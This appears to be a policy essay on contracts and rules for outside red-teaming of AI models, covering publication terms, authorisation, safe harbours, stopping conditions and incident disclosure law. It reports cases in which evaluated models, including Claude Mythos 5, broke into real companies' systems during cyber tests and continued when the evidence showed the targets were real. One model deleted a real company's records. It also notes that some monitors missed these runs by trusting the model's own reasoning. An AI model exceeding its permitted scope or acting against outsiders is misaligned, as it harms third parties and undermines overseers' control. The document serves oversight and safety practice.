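Testers may lose access to unreleased models if the terms are strict. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. The companies were worried about trade secrets, particularly that evaluators working inside one company might take what they learned to a rival.

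A developer may also refuse because it fears leaks, which can happen even when the test finds nothing wrong. Suppose every published report carries an expected loss of 5 from leaked secrets. The developer with a 5% risk of a severe finding now expects 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 and refuses, although its system is probably fine. A right to remove only trade secrets would bring the figure back to 4.5. The loss from a severe finding would stay at 100, so a clean report would remain almost as credible. A full veto would also persuade the developer, but it would make a clean report much less credible to readers.

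Information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, according to another person who spoke to Reuters. A developer can therefore come to apply a narrow right more broadly unless someone else can check how it is used.

There is some evidence that strict terms don't always drive developers away. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Reuters saw one contract which stated that laboratories already using it let reviewers publish confidential details without the company's consent. But a developer can accept the principle and still limit access. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that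 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. It is unclear whether publication terms affected the access offered.

A tester can also start on weak terms and improve them. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was all under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies. METR called these projects informal pilots or research collaborations and asked people not to describe them as audits. By October 2026, Anthropic was announcing that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR is one organisation, and public concern was growing fast during this period, so other testers may not be able to improve their terms in the same way. But METR was right to ask people not to call its early work audits. A confidential test can be well worth doing if the developer repairs what it finds,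 as long as nobody presents it as public assurance.

Rules fixed early may also be wrong for a new kind of finding. A 90-day embargo could be far too long for an attack that criminals are already using, and too short for a behavioural flaw that needs months of retraining. Letting a neutral reviewer shorten or extend the embargo reduces much of this risk, and both parties can agree to change the rules for findings they haven't made yet. The reviewer can still misjudge something new. But waiting until the finding arrives is also risky, because although the parties would know more about the flaw by then, they would also know which disclosure terms suited them.

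Testers may also slant their work towards what they are allowed to publish. If a contract lets them write freely about cyberattacks but makes them withhold anything on biological weapons, a researcher whose career depends on publications will be tempted to spend more time on cyberattacks. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described how people who do several tasks neglect the ones that earn them nothing. The contract can fix how much time goes to each area and pay for that work whether or not anyone may publish the results. It could also let testers announce the kind and severity of a finding without revealing the details, which would give them some credit.

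These measures probably reduce the slant without removing it, since good red teaming depends on following hunches that no test plan can specify. Leaving the disclosure terms open wouldn't help either. Testers who don't know what they may publish will guess, and if the developer also chooses whom to invite back, it is safest for them to guess that they may publish only what the developer would like to read.

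### The silent exit

In its pilot, published in May 2026 as the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR offered companies a silent exit, meaning they could withdraw without any public announcement. This term conflicts with much of the reasoning above. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but they had no editorial control.

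The effect of a silent exit depends on when a company can use it. A company that leaves before there are any results doesn't know what they would show, so its departure doesn't hide any particular finding. A company that can leave after seeing the results can veto publication of the findings about it. This is in one respect more powerful than an ordinary veto, because readers who don't know a test took place can't notice that the report is missing and guess why.

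A company would like this because it can walk away from a severe finding without loss. With the same numbers as before, a developer with a 5% risk expects to gain 9.5 from joining, compared with 4.5 under strict terms. A developer with a 20% risk expects to gain 8 instead of losing 12. There is no longer a break-even point, so any developer with some chance of a clean result should join.

A silent exit can affect what a clean report means for a particular company because tests miss some flaws. If tests caught every flaw, every company with one would have left, and a clean report would mean as much with a silent exit as without one. Suppose that 10% of systems have a severe flaw and that a test catches half of them, which gives the same 5% chance of a severe finding as before. Out of 1,000 systems, 950 get a clean report, and 50 of those have a flaw that the test missed. A reader who sees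 a clean report can therefore lower their estimate of the risk from 10% to 5.3%.

If the 50 developers with severe findings can leave silently and try a second tester without repairing anything, and that tester also catches half, another 25 flawed systems get a clean report. Of the 975 clean reports, 75 are then wrong, or 7.7%. A third attempt raises the figure to almost 9%. With unlimited attempts it reaches 10%, and a reader learns nothing from a clean report. These figures assume that each tester has a fresh chance of missing the flaw, so they overstate the problem if testers all use similar methods. A developer that repairs the flaw before trying again deserves its clean report, but readers can't distinguish it from one that only looked for a less thorough tester.

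Even if no developer tries twice, a silent exit makes clean reports less informative because riskier developers also sign. Suppose careful developers have 1,000 systems, 10% of them with a severe flaw, and riskier developers have another 1,000, 40% of them with a severe flaw. Suppose also that the test misses half of these flawed systems. Under strict terms, only the careful developers sign, and 50 of their 950 clean reports are wrong, or 5.3%. With a silent exit, the riskier developers sign too, adding 800 clean reports, of which 200 are wrong. A reader who can't tell the groups apart then faces a 14% chance that a system with a clean report has a severe flaw.

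The same example also provides the best argument for the silent exit. Under strict terms, testing finds 50 flaws, all at the careful developers. With the exit it finds 250, most of them at developers who would otherwise have stayed away. If they fix the flaws they learn about, the public may be safer even though it knows less. So the exit is easier to defend for a pilot, where METR needed companies to try something unfamiliar, than for a permanent scheme meant to show the public which developers to trust. METR's public report discussed risks across the companies and did not certify each one as clean, so these figures illustrate how the exit works and don't measure any error in METR's conclusions.

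A less demanding version would let companies leave silently only until the tester shares its first results. Or the tester could publish the number of withdrawals without the names. Readers would then know how much selection had taken place, though there are so few leading developers that they could often guess who had left. The simplest solution is to announce the engagement at the start, so that people will ask why if no results appear. Anthropic did this on 15 October 2026, when it said that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, and METR published its assessment three weeks later.

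## What may testers do, and when must they stop?

Rules of engagement need an authorisation clause setting out what testers may attack, how, and with whose permission. If the clause is vague, testers may learn its limits only when someone suspends their account or calls the police. Testing can also harm people outside the contract. In 2026, models from several developers got into the systems of real companies during security tests that should have been sealed off.

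### What the permission should cover

The clause should specify the exact model version and which safeguards are active. Permission to attack a test version doesn't extend to the public product, where an attack that overloads the service would affect ordinary users. If the developer switches safeguards off for the test, the clause should also specify what will contain the model instead.

The clause should be equally precise about methods. A developer may be willing to let testers write jailbreaks by hand, but not send a million automated prompts or trick employees into revealing passwords. The simplest rule for data is to use invented records. If testers might still come across real people's information, the clause should specify what they do next.

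Connected services are the easiest to overlook. An AI agent, a model that can take actions over many steps, may be able to send email, buy things or change files belonging to people who never agreed to a test. The clause can list the services the agent may use, and the developer can disconnect the rest or replace them with dummies.

All of this depends on the person who signs having the authority to permit it, which isn't always obvious.

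### The Iowa courthouse arrests

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security company Coalfire to test its computer systems and buildings. Two Coalfire employees, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County Courthouse late one night that September and set off an alarm. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), they waited for the police, and six officers checked their authorisation and told them they were free to go. Then the county sheriff arrived and had them jailed. They faced up to seven years in prison on charges of burglary and possession of burglary tools. Prosecutors had dropped all charges by early February 2020 (Security Today, *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared*, 2020).

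The two men had an authorisation letter, but county officials said it was invalid because the county, not the state, owned the courthouse, according to KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*. Two former federal prosecutors who investigated were unsure whether state court officials could grant after-hours access to a county building. They also found that no lawyer for the courts had reviewed the agreement, and that court officials and Coalfire gave different accounts of when the break-ins were supposed to happen.

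In January 2026, more than six years after the arrests, the county and the sheriff agreed to pay the testers $600,000 to settle their lawsuit. In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, the testers' lawyer, Diaz (2026), called the dispute a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch. De Mercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised. But a settlement doesn't decide who had the power to let them in, so another tester in the same position could face the same argument.

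The county's written consent would have removed most of that argument. NIST's template already calls for consent from anyone else whose network is part of the target, and the same should apply to buildings. Secrecy is a harder problem. Diaz says the test had to be kept from the police to be realistic, while the investigators thought that both the courts and Coalfire had overlooked the risks of secrecy. One compromise is to tell a single senior officer and give testers the number of a client representative who will answer at any hour. According to Diaz, the Judicial Branch did its best to distance itself from the two men, so the contract should also require the client to confirm the authorisation promptly and pay for the testers' defence.

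The dispute also led to less testing. Iowa's chief justice sensibly ordered a lawyer's review of future contracts, but also banned physical break-ins and limited tests at county courthouses to business hours. As a result, the courts can no longer learn whether a burglar could get in after hours, which Coalfire was there to find out.

### Products built on another company's model

Testers of an AI product may also need the model developer's permission, because the company that sells the product often doesn't own the model inside it. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on a developer's model and hires a tester. The bank can authorise attacks on its own website, instructions and filters. But the tester's jailbreak prompts go to the developer's model through the bank's account, and the bank can't waive the developer's terms of use. The developer may mistake the test for a real attack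 and suspend the account, which would cut off the chatbot for all the bank's customers.

The bank may still be responsible for testing. The law firm CMS, in *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a company that combines its own data with another firm's model is responsible for red teaming the result. The bank may need permission from several organisations to test the whole product.

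| Part of the chatbot | Who can permit an attack on it | A sensible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Website, instructions and filters | The bank | Test a copy, not the live service |
| The model | The developer | Named account, dates and methods |
| Rented servers | The hosting company | Whatever its testing rules allow |
| Payment or email service | The company that runs the service | Replace it with a dummy |
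| Customer records | The bank, within privacy law | Use invented customers |

The developer's permission should be in writing, and the tester should have a copy. Running the test from a separate account also helps, because the live chatbot will keep working if the developer's staff suspend the test account despite the permission.

### Legal risk and safe harbour

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits, and in many cases prosecution, against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. It isn't clear how this applies to a jailbreak, since the tester has a valid account and sends the model text, as any customer does. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly, holding that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose had not violated it because he was entitled to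 use that database. The ruling probably helps testers who only break terms of use, but not those whose attack gets them into files they had no right to open.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly gain unauthorised access to programs or data. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control it or has consent from someone who is, so a signature from the wrong organisation is a problem there, as it was in Iowa. Parliament passed the Act without a defence for good-faith research.

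*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to reduce these risks. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue or threaten researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. It would regard their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waive any terms of use that forbid it. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would try not to suspend researchers' accounts. It would also offer a transparent appeal and reinstate anyone it had penalised wrongly. In return, researchers would stay within scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it immediately and delete their copies.

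Researchers need a promise that they won't be sued and a promise that they won't lose their accounts, because either can end a project. Neither promise binds prosecutors. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that "good-faith security research should not be charged", but its definition of that research concerns security flaws and may not cover someone checking whether a model gives racist answers. In some places it is illegal to generate certain images or videos even for a test.

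Criminals could pose as researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the accounts. Researchers who broke the rules would lose their protection.

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers as of March 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The safe harbours that existed mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and left out jailbreaks. Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gives little assurance to researchers whose findings embarrass the company. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process for suspended accounts only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

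The researchers also knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often, and repeatedly banned an artist who had reported that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". The other cases are mostly anonymous and come from the researchers' own circle, so they show that suspensions happened but not how often.

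After seeing a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous. Later in 2024, Anthropic began offering invited researchers rewards for universal jailbreaks, but this doesn't help people it hasn't invited. The 2024 review is too old to show how any of the seven treats researchers today, so uninvited testers should keep a dated copy of the policy they relied on. Testers with a contract can have both promises written into it, with someone other than the developer deciding what counts as good faith.

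### Security tests that reached real companies

The technical set-up also has to match the written permission. Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. The security firm Irregular provides such exercises to several developers. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real organisations' systems because exercises at Irregular had been left connected to the internet.

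Anthropic has published the most about its cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prompts described the exercise to the model as a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which neither company caught by checking the connections beforehand. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope, so the model had no instructions about permitted targets, whatever the two companies had agreed.

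Nobody noticed the incidents for months. Anthropic began looking for them on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken out of a sealed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The first two organisations it reached had not detected anything.

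The first search had missed some runs that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among those runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. A log of which tests could reach the internet would have made the first search much more reliable.

On 5 August, Meta announced that one of its models had entered another company's systems. It blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026). Irregular said it was the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would provide a full retrospective. Two days after the announcement, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent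 Meta a letter asking when it had detected the breach and when it had told those affected.

Google's models entered three companies' systems in May. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), the public learned of this only in September, when Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report. By Anthropic's account, Irregular didn't know about the misconfiguration until late July. If Google's case involved the same fault, it may have gone unnoticed for two months, but about seven weeks still passed between Anthropic's announcement and Google's confirmation. When one firm supplies tests to several developers, its contracts should require it to warn all of them as soon as it finds a fault in a shared set-up.

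The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with a different cause. It gave models internet access on purpose, because a human attacker would have it, but did not tell them what they were forbidden to do with it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some of them directed at real people. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19. The activity began on 25 July. A general security monitor flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only someone's vigilance had prevented it. Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, the software platform the agents had used.

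These incidents also show that developers can't rely on a model to stop itself. In July Anthropic said its models had believed they were in a simulation, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it said it should have avoided such strong claims. Its researchers had rerun the models from points partway through the incidents, changing the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped on its own during the original incident, but continued in most of the reruns. Google says its model also stopped once it detected real systems, according to the aggregator Rankiteo. Given Anthropic's reruns, that is weak evidence that it would stop again.

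### When to stop

Someone other than the model must therefore be able to end a test, and the rules should define when that person must do so. The incidents suggest two conditions for stopping, and tests for dangerous knowledge need a third.

*There are signs of contact with a real system outside the agreed scope.* Testers should act on suspicion without waiting for proof. Suppose an unnecessary stop does 1 unit of harm, in lost time, and continuing against a real system does 100. If *p* is the chance that the system is real, stopping is better when 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/101, about 1%. These numbers are invented, but the real harms are probably just as unequal. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of work, so a mistaken stop would have wasted a day or two at most.

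Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for limiting and stopping tests of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Tests run without internet access by default, and testers verify this before each evaluation. Every prompt lists the permitted targets and actions and phrases limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access can turn out to be false. A real-time monitor ends the run and alerts a person if the model goes out of scope.

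The monitor should track network traffic as well as the model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that some monitors designed to catch sabotage and recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

The model also needs a way to give up. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every task is solvable, since agents often look for other routes when the intended one is blocked. AISI is adding a similar check.

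Cutting off the internet may make a model look less capable than it would be in the hands of a real attacker. AISI plans to allow internet access only where testers can justify it, and to control it more finely. That seems a fair compromise as long as somebody is watching the run.

*The test is harming outsiders, or is about to.* This needs its own condition because a test can hurt people while staying within its technical limits. AISI had allowed its agents onto the internet, so a rule against contact with real systems would not have stopped them. The rules should cover deceiving a real person, changing or deleting someone else's data, and disrupting a service that people rely on. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, deleted records belonging to a real company.

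Anyone working on the test should be able to stop it without asking permission. They should then end related runs, since the same fault may affect those. AISI did this and disabled access to the models later that day, according to Pinsent Masons. Testers should also stay out of the affected system, because going back in to clean up would be another unauthorised entry. Longpre and colleagues proposed a rule to delete all copies of other people's data, but it needs an exception here because the affected organisation may need the record to work out what happened. One named person should keep the record until the organisation has done so. The rules should also set the deadline for telling that organisation and any authorities.

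*A dangerous output is enough evidence that the model needs fixing.* Suppose a tester is checking whether a model will help with a biological weapon, and a specialist confirms that one answer would give real help. A more complete answer would add little to the case for fixing the model and would create more material that could leak. The tester should stop developing the answer and store the existing output under the agreed terms.

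The developer will want to know how often the model gives such an answer, which a single reply can't show. The tester can estimate this without collecting full answers by repeating the prompt 200 times and cutting off each reply once it is clear whether the model has refused. If the model complies 10 times, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. This rate measures how often the model starts to help, and it could overstate the danger because some of the full replies might have been useless. The parties can agree in advance on how many full answers the specialist may check.

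A developer could abuse any of these conditions to halt a test that was going badly. To prevent this, the rules can require a written reason for every stop, add the lost time to the end of the engagement, and allow a reviewer chosen when the contract is signed to order a restart once the cause is fixed. Restarting need not take long. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents, and by 31 August they were running again under the new practices. A stop should also not affect the tester's right to report earlier findings, or the developer could use it to block their disclosure.

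## Who must be told of a serious finding, and how soon?

The rules should name everyone who will be told of a severe finding and set a deadline for each. The usual order is the developer, other developers whose models share the flaw, businesses that use the model, government, and then the public. Telling more organisations lets more of them protect people, but it also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 2% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak rises to 18% with ten recipients and 64% with fifty. Most recipients therefore shouldn't get the details, since a business, for example, can switch off a feature without knowing the exact prompts that break it.

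### From the developer to the public

The developer normally hears first because it can change the model, add a filter or postpone a release. A tester should send a short notice within a day of believing that a finding is real, and the full evidence once a colleague has reproduced it. The notice should go to a named person with the authority to act, through a secure channel, since ordinary email isn't secure enough for weapon instructions. The developer may use its head start to bury the finding or prepare a lawsuit. A publication date that the developer can't move alone reduces the risk of burial, and a safe harbour reduces the risk of a lawsuit.

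If the attack might work on other developers' models, they need to know about it. But telling them could reveal something about the first developer's model to competitors, some of which may have poor security. The computer hardware industry faced the same problem in June 2017, when Google told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about the processor flaws later named Meltdown and Spectre. The companies planned to go public on 9 January 2018, but outsiders worked out much of the problem from changes to the Linux operating system, and the announcement came six days early. Companies outside the group then had to respond in a hurry. An AI contract can let the tester send other developers a description of the attack, without the first developer's confidential information, as soon as there is good reason to think it works on their models.

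Businesses that build on the model are harder to reach. Stanford HAI reports that Nicholas Carlini, who helped extract training data from ChatGPT, said at a 2024 workshop that it was unclear whom to tell when a flaw in a model also affects every company whose software connects to it. The tester rarely knows who these companies are, and there may be thousands of them, so telling them all is almost the same as telling the public. The developer has the customer list, so the contract should require it to send the warning by a set date and limit the warning to protective steps, such as turning off file uploads. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies and can at most warn the platforms that host them.

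Government agencies can provide experts who are cleared to judge a weapons finding, and can warn several companies at once. But an agency might keep the flaw secret for its own use. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software vulnerabilities or keep them for intelligence work. Since 2021, China has required companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, and Western security researchers worry that the reports help state hackers. Leaving government out is also risky, because officials may not learn of a serious flaw before the public does. Intel told members of Congress that it had not informed US cybersecurity officials about Meltdown and Spectre before the news broke. The contract can name the agency, who will contact it, and what kind of finding requires a call, so that the parties don't have to improvise.

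The public is usually told last because it includes attackers. Publication lets customers choose safer products, lets other researchers check whether a fix works and gives the developer a reason to hurry. People can get most of these benefits by knowing only that a flaw exists, how serious it is and whether the developer has fixed it.

### Where 45 and 90 days came from

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated responses to computer security problems since 1988. In 2000 it adopted a policy of publishing software vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not the software's maker had produced a patch. The deadline gave companies time to write a patch and pushed them to do so. The policy allowed CERT/CC to publish earlier or later in unusual cases, such as when attackers were already using the flaw.

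When Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, started in 2014, it gave companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the technical details. Since 2021, it has waited another 30 days if the company fixes the flaw in time, so that users can install the patch. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the limit is seven days. Companies fixed 351 of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported under its standard deadline between 2019 and 2021, or 93%. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days to 52 over roughly the same period. Other things may have sped up repairs, but the deadline was evidently feasible.

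Both limits rest on the assumption that a patch will usually exist by the end of the embargo, so that publication does much less harm then than it would have done on the first day. Suppose that publishing an unrepaired flaw does 100 units of harm and that each day of silence does 0.3, because people keep relying on a faulty product and attackers may find the flaw themselves. Waiting 90 days then costs 27. If *p* is the chance that the developer fixes the flaw in that time, the expected benefit of waiting is

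100*p* − 27

With invented harm figures, waiting to disclose is worth 66 if the chance of a fix is 93% and −17 if it is 10%, with a break-even point of 27%. The sign changes whatever the exact figures, because a flaw that is still unpatched on day 91 is as dangerous as it was on day one, and the embargo has only kept people uninformed.

When nobody can fix a jailbreak, the tester can publish a warning early and withhold the method for as long as it would help attackers. Project Zero began a trial of a similar policy in July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the company and product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details.

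An embargo can also be useful when the developer can't repair the model but can protect people another way, such as by adding a filter or withdrawing a feature. The contract should then tie the end of the embargo to that step. For example, the embargo could end when the filter is working or after 30 days, whichever comes first.

### Transluce's two categories

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the non-profit AI evaluator last updated on 27 August 2026, treats security vulnerabilities differently from most other flaws. It defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible flaw that is clearly defined, is widely agreed to be undesirable, has a specific and feasible technical fix, and could cause near-term harm by giving malicious actors meaningful uplift (extra ability to do damage). Transluce generally tells the developer first and, if the system is already public, generally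 publishes within 60 days of that notice. The two sides can agree on a longer wait if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If other developers' systems may have the same flaw, Transluce may also tell those developers and the platforms that host their systems.

Most of what Transluce studies falls into the second category, behavioural flaws. Its examples include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), manipulation and hate speech. It sets no notice period for these and may give no notice at all. It decides case by case, considering whether a specific fix exists and whether the developer is likely to make it during a notice period. It also considers whether secrecy would help or harm public safety, since publicity might lead customers to safer products without helping malicious actors much.

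The distinction makes sense given the arithmetic above. Publishing evidence that a chatbot flatters its users gives attackers almost nothing, so there is little reason to wait even if the developer could fix the problem. But the categories don't fit severe jailbreaks well. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, along with safeguard weaknesses tied to cyberattacks or biological weapons, but its definition also requires a feasible fix, which many of these flaws lack. A developer and a tester who borrowed the policy for a contract could disagree about whether the 60-day limit applies to the findings where it matters most. A safer contract would have them judge separately whether the details would help an attacker and whether the developer can fix the flaw.

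| | A fix is feasible | No fix is in sight |
|---|---|---|
| **Details would help attackers** | Embargo of 60 days, then publish | Publish an early warning and withhold the method |
| **Details would not help attackers** | Short notice to the developer, then publish | Publish without an embargo |

Two of Transluce's other provisions would work in a contract. It may withhold some of its attack prompts even from the developer, so that it can check later whether the developer has fixed the wider problem or only blocked the examples it was given. It may also give no advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers, which gives developers who want early warning a reason to protect researchers.

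Transluce's policy offers the least protection for tests before release. Its 60-day limit covers only publicly available systems, and Transluce acknowledges that a non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from following the policy. In that case, it promises to keep to the policy's spirit. A tester with access to an unreleased model therefore needs the time limit in the contract. A sensible limit would be 60 days after notice, or the day of release if the developer releases the model sooner without fixing the flaw.

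### Standard reports and a coordination centre

A tester who is free to warn everyone may still not know how to reach them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes adopting more practices from software security, including a standard flaw report. The report would record the system and version, the circumstances, how to reproduce the flaw, how common and severe it seems, and who might be affected. A developer who receives hundreds of reports could then sort them without asking each researcher for the basics.

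Longpre and colleagues would pair the form with rules of engagement that show researchers how to act in good faith. They also want developers to run disclosure programmes that accept reports of more than security bugs and protect the people who send them. Their most ambitious proposal is a coordination centre that would receive reports and pass them to every developer, business and agency that a flaw might affect, much as CERT/CC does for software. The centre would be most useful for attacks that carry over between models, because the finder would send one report to a centre that already had the right contacts.

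Before the paper, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a framework for "coordinated flaw disclosures" at the 2024 workshop, with a way to settle disputes over whether something counts as a flaw. Carnegie Mellon already had an AI security incident response team. Its technical director, Lauren McIlvenny, told the workshop that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. If so, existing software channels could handle many AI reports, but they are less suited to the rest, especially harmful behaviour not caused by a programming error.

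Some arrangements for reporting serious findings now exist. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement among its member companies to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This helps with attacks that work on more than one company's models, but only members take part. The AI Evaluator Forum has issued a standard for independent testing, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy. Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with that requirement. California has opened a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents in confidence, as described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. On 10 November 2026 New York opened a portal for developers to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

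None of these appears to be the centre that Longpre and colleagues proposed, which would accept reports of any serious flaw from anyone and pass them to everyone affected. Until one exists, the parties can partly fill the gap by attaching a list of security contacts at other developers to the contract and stating that the tester may use it without asking again.

### Reports that the law requires

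The European Union, California and New York all require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, and a contract with a tester can't release a developer from that duty. Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Rules | Deadline for a report | Position in December 2026 |
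|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary way of complying with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

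The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer that has signed the code of practice must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in disrupting critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

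The two American laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and they define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same way. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) sets out California's version, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives New York's. Three of the four triggers require actual harm:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this leads to death or injury;
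- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk must also come from particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The fourth trigger is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

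Under SB 53, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the copy of the statute on CounselStack. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). A tester's written notice could therefore start the clock before the developer has finished its own investigation. The notice should be dated and list the facts, since the two sides may later disagree about when the developer knew enough. In New York, failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

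Telling a state agency about a finding doesn't make it public, because California and New York both exempt these reports from their public records laws. California must produce a yearly summary, with names removed, from 1 January 2027, and New York from the start of 2028. Both states also accept reports from members of the public, which presumably includes testers. A non-disclosure agreement could discourage a tester from filing one. Whistleblower laws may protect some people who report anyway, but the contract should still expressly permit reports to the authorities.

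The deadlines may change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law before it took effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the Trump administration wants a federal law in place of differing state ones. Both states can already let developers comply through an equivalent federal reporting rule, if there is one. A contract that refers to "any legal duty to report" is therefore more likely to stay accurate than one that specifies 72 hours.

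### Flaws found before release

Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model gives working help with a biological weapon. Three of the four American triggers don't apply because nobody has died or been injured, and the fourth doesn't because the model hasn't deceived its developer. The finding isn't a serious incident under the EU's definition either, because nothing has yet gone wrong in the world. The incident laws don't cover what may be the most important finding a red team could make. This is largely by design, since California's law, as reproduced on the Emerging Technology Observatory's page *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describes incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts".

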